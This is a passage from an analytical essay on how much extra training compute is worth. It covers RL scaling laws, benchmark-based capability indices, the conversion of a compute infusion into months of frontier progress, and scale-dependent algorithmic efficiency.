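Some design choices raised the ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. So did a different loss function (the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model), larger batches, a larger model and longer reasoning, though by different amounts. Raising the answer limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. These included how the developer averages the loss, normalises rewards and keeps chips busy while new answers are still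 being written. The division isn't strict, because removing single components from the finished recipe hardly changed the ceiling, even for some that had raised it earlier.

These curves are far steeper than Ord's, probably because OpenAI's charts don't follow one fixed recipe. ScaleRL had a steepness of about 2, so it went from 20% to 80% of its total gain with four times the compute. A curve that needs 10,000 times the compute to cover the same range has a steepness of only 0.3. A recipe with a steepness of 2 makes nearly all of its gain within two orders of magnitude of compute, so a rise that continues for four probably required raising the ceiling several times, for instance with harder problems or longer reasoning.

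This means the return to RL from an infusion of compute depends on what else the developer scales up. Starting at the midpoint, a tenfold increase in compute takes a model with B = 2 from 50% to 99% of its possible gain. A further tenfold increase adds about 1% of the possible gain, unless the developer also has new problems to train on or a larger model to train.

### Straight lines and how far they extend

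Most RL runs stop well before a ceiling becomes visible. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, therefore compared the S-curve with a simpler law, in which each doubling of RL compute adds the same number of points:

R(C) = R₀ + b × ln(C / C_ref)

Here b is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They report an average R² above 0.99 for both laws over the first 200 steps, though the straight-line fits for single benchmarks ranged from 0.85 to 0.98. Multiplying each slope by ln 10 gives the gain from ten times the RL compute.

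| Benchmark | Gain after maths training | Gain after maths and code training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 13 points | 22 points |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 9 points | 11 points |
| MATH500 (maths) | 6 points | 7 points |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 3 points | 4 points |
| ACPBench (planning) | 11 points | 13 points |

Ord's reading of the RL charts fits these results fairly well. OpenAI's curves rise by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The two AIME 2024 slopes, which come from a different model and a chart with proper units on its axis, fall on either side of that figure. The lower AIME 2025 slopes suggest that, if anything, Ord overestimated the gains from RL. The average answer also grew longer during these runs, so part of each gain comes from inference.

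To test the fitted laws' predictions, Cheng and colleagues continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The laws predicted mathematics scores and the overall average reliably, but did worse on coding and planning, where scores were noisier. The maths-only run stayed close to the straight line, but the mixed run began to level off, so the line increasingly overestimated its performance. The data are often insufficient to locate a ceiling. For example, the best-fitting S-curve for the maths-only run on LiveCodeBench had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. Doubling compute also tests a shorter extrapolation than is needed to value a tenfold increase.

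Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, covered a wider range of model sizes. They trained 63 Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The share of test problems a model got wrong fell as a power of RL compute, with an R² above 0.99, and a law fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted the results of the 72-billion-parameter model. A power law also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models. Larger models improved faster, but this advantage levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. On a small budget, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the largest because it could take more training steps.

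Compute is only part of the cost of RL if fresh problems are scarce, but Tan and colleagues found that developers can reuse problems many times. With the total amount of training fixed, using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm. At 100 times, the models began to overfit.

The longest extrapolation comes from video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing programs from scratch and predicted their performance up to two orders of magnitude beyond the fitted data. Average game scores rose too unevenly to extrapolate, so they compared every pair of programs on the same set of levels and converted the wins into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Elo rose by 241 points per order of magnitude of compute in one game and 224 in the other, which means a program with ten times the compute of another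 would beat it on about four levels in five.

Even so, Zheng and colleagues doubt that such laws exist for every environment. In one of their games, the best model size at first shrank as compute rose, though it grew overall. Meta reports smooth gains for a commercial language model. Its scores on training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and its accuracy also improved on problems outside the training set. However, Meta's charts plot steps rather than compute, so they can't give an exchange rate.

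### How pretraining changes the return to RL

Ord's formula adds separate gains from pretraining and RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that the two interact. Trying many combinations of both stages takes too much compute with large language models, so they trained small models to play chess. They pretrained the models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. A model was rewarded only if it found every move of the solution.

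Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, puzzle scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of RL compute. They rose faster for models that had seen more pretraining data, and ranking the models by their loss after pretraining predicted their ranking by score after RL almost perfectly. A 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on mathematical text showed the same pattern at 14 stages of pretraining. A developer that spends extra compute on pretraining would therefore also improve the return on its later RL. Ord's rates don't include this benefit.

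The best share of compute for RL also rose with total compute, from 5% to 32% for the smallest of the four models in the main comparison. Using their fitted law, Shen and colleagues calculated that the best share across model sizes would rise from about 20% to 28%. Ord's slopes imply a constant 25%, near the middle of this range, but the rising share means that RL's return improved relative to pretraining as budgets grew. If that continued at the frontier, Ord's rate of three to one would be too pessimistic for large developers. However, the calculation stops at 10²¹ FLOP, more than four orders of magnitude below a frontier run.

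RL did much less to raise the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts. It hardly changed that score for the larger models, and more pretraining often raised it further. Cheng and colleagues found a similar limit in mathematics. Before RL, Qwen3-14B solved 32% of AIME 2024 problems with four attempts at each. After RL on maths, it solved 33% with one attempt. The training helped about as much as making four attempts and always picking the right answer if there was one. But with 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 90% and the trained one 83%. On problems where a computer can check each answer with little compute, some of the compute that would go to RL may be more useful for repeated attempts.

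### Skills outside the training tasks

Nearly all these curves measure performance on problems much like the training problems. Khatri and colleagues chose such problems because scores on them are easier to predict, and they leave open how well the gains generalise. They did find that AIME scores rose along with scores on the held-out problems, and that joint training on mathematics and code gave a smooth curve for each.

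The results are poor on tasks less similar to the training tasks. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests of varying difficulty but barely helped with coding or science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 14% to 33% on AIME 2024 and from 29% to 35% on LiveCodeBench, but lowered it from 66% to 60% on following instructions and from 31% to 23% on using software tools. The effect also depends on the model, since Google's Gemma 3, trained on the same problems, improved from 43% to 53% on the tool-use test.

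Frontier developers deal with this by training on many kinds of task, and Epoch AI suggests that much of the effort since o3 went into new subjects rather than into more RL on mathematics and code. A developer with ten times the RL compute could use it all on one subject, or could train on ten subjects with as much compute as one gets now. A curve for a single benchmark shows only the gain from more training on one subject, while a broad index would also include the gain from covering more subjects.

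The exchange rate of three to one is uncertain because its inputs come from different tasks. The pretraining slope k comes from an index of many benchmarks, Ord's RL slope comes from one mathematics contest, and the link between them comes partly from a board game. None of these studies plots a broad index such as the ECI against RL compute, so for now the rate is best read as an estimate for contest mathematics, where RL has had its greatest success. The first orders of magnitude of RL compute could return considerably more in subjects where RL has hardly been used, provided that developers can find tasks with checkable answers.

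## When the shape of the curve changes the number of months

How much capability extra compute adds depends on whether returns are smooth, saturating or full of jumps. But the number of months it is worth may not depend on the shape of the curve at all, because progress at the frontier may have to follow the same curve.

Let capability be any strictly increasing function F of effective compute, which means only that more effective compute always gives more capability. Suppose that a developer and the frontier both start with effective compute E. An infusion raises the developer's effective compute to m × E at once, and its capability to F(m × E). After t years the frontier's effective compute is E × e^(gt), so the frontier catches up when

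F(E × e^(gt)) = F(m × E)

A strictly increasing function never takes the same value at two different points, so E × e^(gt) must equal m × E. Then t = ln(m) / g, and

months = 12 × ln(m) / g

F cancels, so the effective-compute formula holds for a curve of any shape. The model of Whitfill and colleagues has the same property. They initially assume only that F has a slope at every point, and in their equation for the growth of the time horizon, that slope multiplies both the growth of compute and the growth of efficiency.

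Three invented curves show the effect. Suppose that the frontier's effective compute grows 27-fold a year, so that g is 3.3.

- On the smooth curve, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 0.39 index units, the average for the Llama families.
- On the saturating curve, the first tenfold increase adds 0.20 units, the next 0.10 and so on, towards a ceiling 0.40 units above the start.
- On the stepped curve, a tenfold increase adds only 0.02 units, but there is a jump of 0.60 units at 6.3 times the starting compute.

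| Curve | Gain from 3.2 times the compute | Gain from 10 times | Gain from 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Saturating | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Stepped | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Months the frontier needs, on any curve | 4.2 | 8.4 | 16.8 |

Extra compute therefore adds the same number of months of progress with or without saturation and jumps, but the capability gained in those months differs. On the saturating curve, 8.4 months of progress add about half as much capability as on the smooth curve. On the stepped curve, capability barely changes for 6.7 months and then jumps.

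This seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which a falling slope cut the value of a tenfold infusion of compute from 8.4 months to 6.3. There, the developer gained 0.29 index units instead of 0.39, while the frontier kept rising by 0.55 units a year. If the frontier climbed the same flattening curve, it would slow down too and need 8.4 months to gain the 0.29 units. Anyone who argues that saturation makes compute worth fewer months therefore has to explain how the frontier keeps rising at the same pace.

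### Where the cancellation fails

One explanation is that the frontier also improves through something the infusion doesn't improve. Suppose longer reasoning adds 0.2 index units a year at the frontier, on top of the climb along F, and the developer uses its infusion only for training. A tenfold infusion is then worth 6.2 months on the smooth curve, 4.5 on the saturating one and 6.7 on the stepped one. The shape matters again because longer reasoning makes up for a small gain from compute sooner than for a large one, and on the stepped curve the frontier still can't catch up until it reaches the jump.

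GPT-5 scores about 12 ECI points more than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI trained it with less compute. Epoch AI notes that capabilities began improving faster when, within a few months, developers used more inference compute, did more RL and trained models to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI can't separate these causes with its data. Only part of the speed-up would count as growth in effective training compute, and a developer that gets more chips can also use some of them for longer reasoning.

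An infusion of compute can be used for experiments that lead to better methods as well as for a larger training run. Whitfill and colleagues use estimates for OpenAI in which a 1% rise in research input eventually raises efficiency by 0.95%, and compute makes up about a third of that input. Ten times the experimental compute would then roughly double efficiency in the long run. Combined with ten times the training compute, this would be worth 11 months, compared with 8.4 for the training compute alone. If compute were the only research input, the combined figure would be 16.3 months. F still cancels in both cases, but the infusion now multiplies effective compute by more than m.

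A change in the frontier's pace causes a different problem. If effective compute grows 27-fold a year for four months and its growth rate then doubles, the frontier needs 6.2 months to match a tenfold infusion. The shape of F still doesn't matter, but no single g describes the whole period. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a more extreme case, in which compute doubles every six months and more capable models speed up research. Its capability index takes about 15 months to rise from 0 to one half and about three more to reach 1, so the same gain is worth far fewer months at the end than at the start. These values were chosen to represent rapid takeoff, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure its size.

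For a developer well behind the frontier, past changes in the pace of progress also affect how many months extra compute is worth. Suppose an infusion of compute raises its best model from 124 to 133 ECI points. According to Epoch AI's trend lines, the frontier took about 17 months to make that gain in 2023 and 2024, so the developer's lag behind the frontier shrinks by about 17 months. At the current pace of 14 points a year, the same nine points are worth only 7.7 months.

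Months stop being a meaningful measure of progress where F is flat. After three tenfold increases on the saturating curve, a fourth adds only 0.025 units, which would raise a score of 50% on a typical benchmark by less than one percentage point. The formula still values it at 8.4 months. If F were exactly flat, the extra compute would add nothing, and the frontier would need no time to match it.

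A nearly flat curve also magnifies measurement error when scores are converted to months. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, a score of 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, an error of 3.2 points equals 2.7 months of progress. If the frontier slowed to two points a year, the same error would equal 19 months, which is more than most infusions of compute are worth.

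The cancellation also holds only if efficiency is a single multiplier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a better method as shifting the curve of capability against compute to the left by the same factor at every level. Suppose instead that a method is worth ten times the compute at the developer's present scale and 20 times at ten times that scale. A tenfold increase in compute then raises effective compute 20-fold, which is worth 10.9 months if g stays at 3.3. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites evidence from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the gains from many past improvements grew with scale in this way.

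Distillation is another exception. In Epoch AI's example, a small language model kept 97% of a larger one's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That is a more than 30-fold gain for a developer that already has the larger model, but it doesn't help anyone build a model beyond the frontier. If an estimate of sixfold yearly software progress included a factor of two from distillation, software progress at the frontier would be threefold a year, and a tenfold infusion would be worth 10.6 months instead of 8.4.

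### Why an uncertain slope still matters

If F cancels, its slope k should not affect the number of months. Yet the estimates from the Llama families range from 6 to 10 months depending on k. The reason is that nobody observes g directly. Researchers can observe the frontier's pace r and, less precisely, the growth of its training compute. They then use k to work out how much of the pace came from better methods. Since r = k × g, a lower k means a higher g:

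| Slope k | Growth of effective compute a year | Software's share of that growth | Months from a tenfold infusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 98-fold | 22-fold | 6.0 |
| 0.168 | 26-fold | 5.9-fold | 8.4 |
| 0.20 | 16-fold | 3.5-fold | 10.0 |

These figures assume that frontier capability rises by 0.55 index units a year and that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If compute contributed less to past gains in capability, better methods must have contributed more, and the frontier will take less time to match the gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

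The same reasoning applies to time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues infer from their elasticity that algorithmic efficiency has grown about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly twofold to 37-fold. If training compute also grows 4.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase in compute is worth 10 months of progress by the central estimate, with an interval of 5.4 to 12.7 months.

Estimates of software progress that don't depend on k avoid this problem. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, which put the halving time of the compute needed for a given result at six to eight months. They would make a tenfold infusion worth between 9.6 and 10.9 months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since one of the three is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

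People who think returns to training compute have already fallen therefore have good reason to value an infusion at less than 8.4 months, but only because the frontier has not slowed. If k has halved since the Llama models and r has not fallen, something else, such as better methods or longer reasoning, is now driving more of the progress. If the frontier slows in proportion to k, the number of months stays the same.

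### The choice of scale

A capability index might itself be misleading. According to *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, benchmark scores stretch some parts of the true range of capability and compress others. Suppose a model's score on FrontierMath's 300 problems rises by 20 percentage points. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems.

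Combining benchmarks doesn't remove the difficulty. Lewis points out that the ECI's equal steps come from assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the data would show which models are more capable but not by how much.

This problem mostly doesn't affect a figure in months, because stretching or compressing the scale only replaces F with another strictly increasing function, which still cancels. For example, Lewis gives the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as 293 and 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, the step between the two models would be larger than all the progress before it, which is hard to believe. In ECI points, the step is only five. But at recent rates, the two measures convert to similar numbers of months, 4.3 for the five ECI points and 5.2 for the rise in time horizon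 of about 1.3 doublings.

The scale still matters for estimates that combine an old slope with a recent pace. Lewis suspects that the apparent speed-up of 2024 is partly an artefact, because new reasoning benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models and separate models more finely than older tests do. If this explained the whole speed-up, the index would stretch recent progress about twofold, and combining the old slope of 0.168 with the recent pace of 0.69 units a year would be a mistake. That combination gives 6.7 months for a tenfold infusion of compute, while the older pace of 0.35, measured on the same part of the scale as the slope, gives 13.2.

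The speed-up that Epoch AI found on three measures persisted under four ways of preparing the data. Lewis argues that the three measures share a flaw, because each joins older, easier tests to newer ones, but concedes that the evidence for an artefact is far from conclusive. Ho and colleagues also found that their method for detecting speed-ups gave false positives 38% of the time, on average, when they tested it on artificial data that contained no speed-up. It is still hard to accept that nothing real changed, since developers did adopt a powerful new way of training models at about that time. But if even part of the speed-up is an artefact, 6.7 months is probably too low.

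### Human standard deviations

A more intuitive scale compares AI with people. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considers models that already match the best human professionals and suggests that ten times as much effective compute would provide three times as many copies of the model, running 1.25 times as fast, with each copy better by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ. If ability follows a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the average is better than 84% of the profession.

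Greenblatt's other version replaces the 1.2 standard deviations with a 20-fold improvement in rank, such as going from 2,000th best to 100th best. The two versions agree only in part of the range, because each further standard deviation above the average improves a person's rank by a larger factor. In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the average ranks about 300,000th, someone three above ranks about 2,700th, and someone four above ranks about 63rd. A gain of 1.2 standard deviations is a roughly 20-fold improvement in rank for someone who starts 1.5 above the average, but about a 100-fold improvement for someone who starts three above.

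Greenblatt prefers standard deviations overall, though rank may fit better around the level of the top humans. Beyond that level, rank seems to predict progress that is too slow. Greenblatt thinks the best Go program developers could train now would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. A steady 20-fold improvement in rank per order of magnitude of compute would not get that far with the compute available.

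The evidence for 1.2 standard deviations comes from several rough comparisons:

- GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations on five exams, with an average of 1.2. Greenblatt puts the gap in effective compute at 10- to 30-fold, which implies about 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude.
- OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about one standard deviation on the last, both in competitive programming and on AIME. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, and Greenblatt thinks the previous step was similar.
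- A version of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing itself, went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best with less than three times the training. This suggests up to four standard deviations per order of magnitude, but Greenblatt notes that progress through the human range was slower in practice.
- People with larger brains have slightly higher IQs on average. Extending this relationship to a tenfold increase gives three to six standard deviations, depending on how brain size corresponds to compute. Greenblatt gives this comparison little weight.

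The first two comparisons are the most relevant, but they measure performance on exams and contests rather than professional work. The second also concerns RL compute. If RL compute returns only a third as much as pretraining compute, as Ord argues, then a gain of one standard deviation per order of magnitude of RL compute would imply a gain of three per order of magnitude of pretraining compute. Greenblatt describes the essay as speculative and the error bars as huge.

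This uncertainty doesn't affect the number of months. If the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as Greenblatt assumes, a tenfold increase is worth 10.2 months whether it brings an improvement of one standard deviation or four.

Greenblatt also converts in the opposite direction, from time to ability. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers, a gap of about three standard deviations. At that pace, 10.2 months of progress is worth 1.3 standard deviations. This is close to 1.2, but the agreement is weak evidence because the two-year figure is an assumption.

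### Decisions that need months and decisions that need a level

Months are the right unit for questions about relative position. If the frontier's effective compute grows 27-fold a year, a developer that is six months behind and improving at the same pace needs 5.2 times as much effective compute to catch up. It can calculate this without knowing what either model can do. A developer choosing between renting more chips now and waiting for better methods doesn't need to know what the models can do either.

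A company that wants to hand work over to AI needs to know the level of capability instead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that it tested six models in November 2026 on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores. A model several months more advanced might or might not meet it. On the stepped curve, 3.2 times the compute gives 4.2 months of progress but no noticeable change in what the model can do. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking whether models can do particular things and comparing samples of their work side by side, instead of relying on a single number.

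Limits on training compute also depend on a level of capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors who want to detect training to a given capability have to monitor more compute as efficiency improves, because developers need less hardware to reach it. At the report's threefold yearly improvement, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years. To set today's figure, inspectors need to know how much compute produces the capability they are worried about, and therefore the shape of F.

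A forecast can connect the two kinds of question. If the frontier is forecast to reach some dangerous or valuable capability in 12 months, a frontier developer that receives a tenfold infusion of compute worth 8.4 months could reach it in 3.6 months, plus the time needed to put the new chips to use. A one-year error in the forecast would be larger than the 8.4 months gained from the infusion.

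## Whether better algorithms need large compute to pay off

The effective-compute formula treats a better method as a fixed multiplier, but the advantage of a scale-dependent algorithm grows with training compute. A developer that knows such a method but has few chips gets only part of its benefit. More compute then gives the developer a larger training run and makes its existing methods work better, a second gain that the formula can miss.

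One reason to suspect that such methods matter is that the design of language models has changed little. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, but their designs are fairly similar. Over that time, software progress of tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, would make the later model about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI suggests that much of the improvement came from better training data, and that a few changes to the algorithms became more valuable as developers scaled up.

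### Experiments on small models

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace where past efficiency gains came from. A 2024 study of published language models had estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that swap one modern component for an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs. They ran these on a small Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer design.

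Most components mattered little. For example, changing how the size of the adjustments to the model varies during training made a difference of less than 5%. The largest gain, 87%, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal values within a manageable range. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model during training, gave 67%, and a better way of encoding word order gave 44%.

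The gains also didn't multiply when combined. The individual results, including the switch from an older type of network, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than a real Model T because the parts don't fit together. The test would then exaggerate how much the engine matters. Including published estimates for changes they couldn't test, such as better data, brings the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

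They then looked for gains that grow with compute. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, and fitted a scaling law to each. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time and carries a summary forward. Reducible loss scaled as compute to the power −0.067 for the LSTMs and −0.093 for the Transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

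On the fitted curves, the Transformer needs about 27 times as much compute to get from 3.4 to 2.5, while an LSTM would need about 100 times as much. Measured against the LSTM, a 27-fold increase in a Transformer's compute is therefore about a 100-fold increase in effective compute.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws favoured making models larger. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that developers should increase model size and text at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the older advice wastes, assuming the Chinchilla law is true. The advantage of the newer advice shrinks at first as compute rises, then grows, reaching 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. Their formula gives about 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP.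 The compute developers actually saved is unknown, because nobody knows how many followed the older advice.

At the 2023 budget, the reconstruction gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 352-fold, the Chinchilla change for 3.7-fold and everything else for 2.6-fold. Because these factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. By that measure, the Transformer and Chinchilla changes, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the decade's progress may have brought only about a 20-fold gain.

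### How far the small experiments can be trusted

The curves come from runs of roughly 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the reconstruction extends them by about five orders of magnitude, so small errors in the exponents have a large effect on the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case.

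A poorly tuned LSTM could also exaggerate the gap. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each type of network, but they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and better settings might exist. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as conclusive evidence against a single multiplier. Epoch AI is rightly more cautious, since the scale dependence could change at untested scales. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* explains that an earlier version of the paper extrapolated to 2025, which is why some reports give larger totals.

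The main result concerns a change every serious developer made years ago, which is a more important limitation for anyone valuing compute today. When Gundlach and colleagues gave a Transformer older components, its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's 0.093. So, apart from the Chinchilla change, the gains from improvements to the Transformer between 2017 and 2023 hardly depended on scale in their experiments.

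Gundlach and colleagues may have missed one exception, the mixture-of-experts model. It divides parts of its network into many "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token, so it needs less compute than a dense model, which uses its whole network for every token. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a flat twofold gain, based on earlier studies. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* and found that the advantage grows with compute as a power law, exceeding sevenfold at 10²² FLOP for a well-chosen design. To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, with less than a seventh of the compute.

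That test covers only one compute budget, so it confirms the size of the advantage but not that the advantage grows with compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that it grows, showing that under some conditions adding experts mainly shifts the scaling curve without making it steeper. Under those conditions, mixture-of-experts would act more like an ordinary multiplier.

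Reinforcement learning (RL) may also depend on scale. Forethought points out that a model has to succeed at some attempts before training can reinforce its successes, so RL may barely work on very small models. Nobody has measured how RL's advantage changes with compute the way Gundlach and colleagues did for Transformers. Data filtering may work better at small scale. Forethought cites a study in which removing poor text helped at small budgets but became less useful as compute rose, until it was best not to filter at all. A developer that relied on filtering would gain less from an infusion of compute than the standard formula predicts.

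*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts major innovations into those that depend on compute and those that don't. In its experiments, compute-independent methods improved small language models, while the benefits of compute-dependent methods emerged as compute rose. Both kinds evidently exist, so the conversion of extra compute to months of progress depends on how much each contributes at the frontier.

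### What data on real models can show

In the index formula, better methods raise the constant b but don't change the slope k, which is another form of the single-multiplier assumption. If new methods also made the line steeper, they would save more compute at large scales than at small ones. Ho and colleagues raise this possibility in an appendix but say they can't test it because they have too few frontier models at widely different levels of compute.

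Their rough data show no clear relationship between training compute and the rate of improvement. They grouped models by training compute and measured how fast the best models in each group improved. If the lines were getting steeper, the groups with more compute would improve faster. Across 19 overlapping groups, the rate ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 index units a year, with a median of about 0.4. The two groups with the most compute improved quickly, at 1.2 units a year, but each contained only three models, and the group with the least compute improved fastest.

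Efficiency has also improved a lot at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain the improvement. A training recipe tuned to one small target may not help elsewhere, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all algorithmic progress needs growing compute.

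Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. The two explanations can overlap, since better data could also make the curve steeper.

### The effect on months

To include scale dependence in the conversion, let C now stand for training compute and A for the part of algorithmic efficiency that is the same at every scale. Effective compute, measured against a fixed older method, is then

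effective compute = A × C^(1 + d)

The exponent d measures how much the gain from a better algorithm depends on scale. When d is zero, effective compute has its ordinary definition. The Transformer's exponent is 0.093 and the LSTM's is 0.067, a ratio of 1.39, so d is 0.39 when the LSTM is the older method. Ten times the compute then gives about 25 times the effective compute.

Let g_C and g_A be the yearly growth of C and A in natural logarithms. The frontier's effective compute grows by (1 + d) × g_C + g_A a year, while an infusion of size m adds (1 + d) × ln(m) at once. Dividing the second by the first gives

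months = 12 × (1 + d) × ln(m) / ((1 + d) × g_C + g_A)

As before, the shape of the curve relating effective compute to capability cancels out. The table shows how many months of progress a one-time tenfold increase in compute is worth if frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

| Yearly growth of scale-free efficiency (A) | d = 0 | d = 0.39 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 months | 18.4 months | 18.4 months |
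| Twofold | 12.6 months | 13.8 months | 14.9 months |
| Threefold | 10.6 months | 12.0 months | 13.5 months |
| Sixfold | 8.4 months | 9.9 months | 11.5 months |

The top row shows the case in which all progress follows compute. With g_A at zero, 1 + d cancels and the formula becomes 12 × ln(m) / g_C. The frontier can match a tenfold infusion only by using ten times as much compute itself. The infusion is therefore worth 17 months if frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, 20 months if it grows fourfold, and 30 months if it grows only 2.5-fold.

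At those growth rates, 17 to 20 months is best taken as an upper limit for the training run alone. Ho and colleagues found that, in every group, models with the same training compute improved from year to year, which would not happen if all progress followed compute. The gains at GPT-2's level also suggest that some progress did not follow compute.

The values of d and g_A have to refer to the same older method. Gundlach and colleagues show how much this matters with a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. They assume these models have a constant twofold advantage over dense Transformers, so efficiency doesn't grow at all by that measure, but it grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. The models are identical in both cases, so extra compute should be worth the same number of months, and it is as long as d and g_A use the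 same reference.

Multiplying every existing estimate by 1.39 would therefore be a mistake. Ho and colleagues derived their estimate of sixfold yearly software progress from slopes within families of Transformers. Those slopes already include what the models' methods gain from scale, so the 8.4 months calculated from them needs no correction for the switch from LSTMs. That figure could still be too low for newer methods that scale better than Llama's.

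The correction does apply to an estimate that compares each year's frontier methods with an LSTM at that year's frontier scale, which keeps growing. If efficiency measured that way rose sixfold a year, the standard formula would give 8.4 months, but the true value would be 11.7. Published estimates are often hard to classify. Epoch AI notes that statistical estimates tend to assume that efficiency gains don't depend on scale, while estimates that track the compute needed for a fixed capability have too little data to detect any dependence.

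### Algorithms that have to wait for compute

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple model, in which T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms:

capability = min(A, T) × T

The minimum means that better algorithms help only up to the compute available to use them. Suppose A is 100. A developer with T = 10 can use only a tenth of that, so its capability is 100. Ten times the compute raises its capability to 10,000, a hundredfold gain. Another tenfold increase in compute raises capability only tenfold, because the algorithms are now the limit.

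If A and T are equal at the frontier and both grow 4.5-fold a year, a developer with the frontier's algorithms but a tenth of its compute would gain 18.4 months from a tenfold increase in compute. A developer already at the frontier would gain half as much, 9.2 months, because its algorithms can't yet make full use of the extra compute. In this model, capability would eventually stop at T² if compute stopped growing everywhere, however good the algorithms became.

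The model is meant as an extreme case, and Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for why past algorithms favoured large scale. Developers were increasing their compute, so they had little reason to look for methods that wouldn't work in large runs. A developer that expected to stay short of chips might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

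This would reduce the benefit of extra compute at first. A developer that had spent years improving small runs might have methods that lose their advantage in larger ones. It would then need time to find or adopt methods that scale, which the 18.4-month estimate assumes it already has.

### What extra experiments are worth

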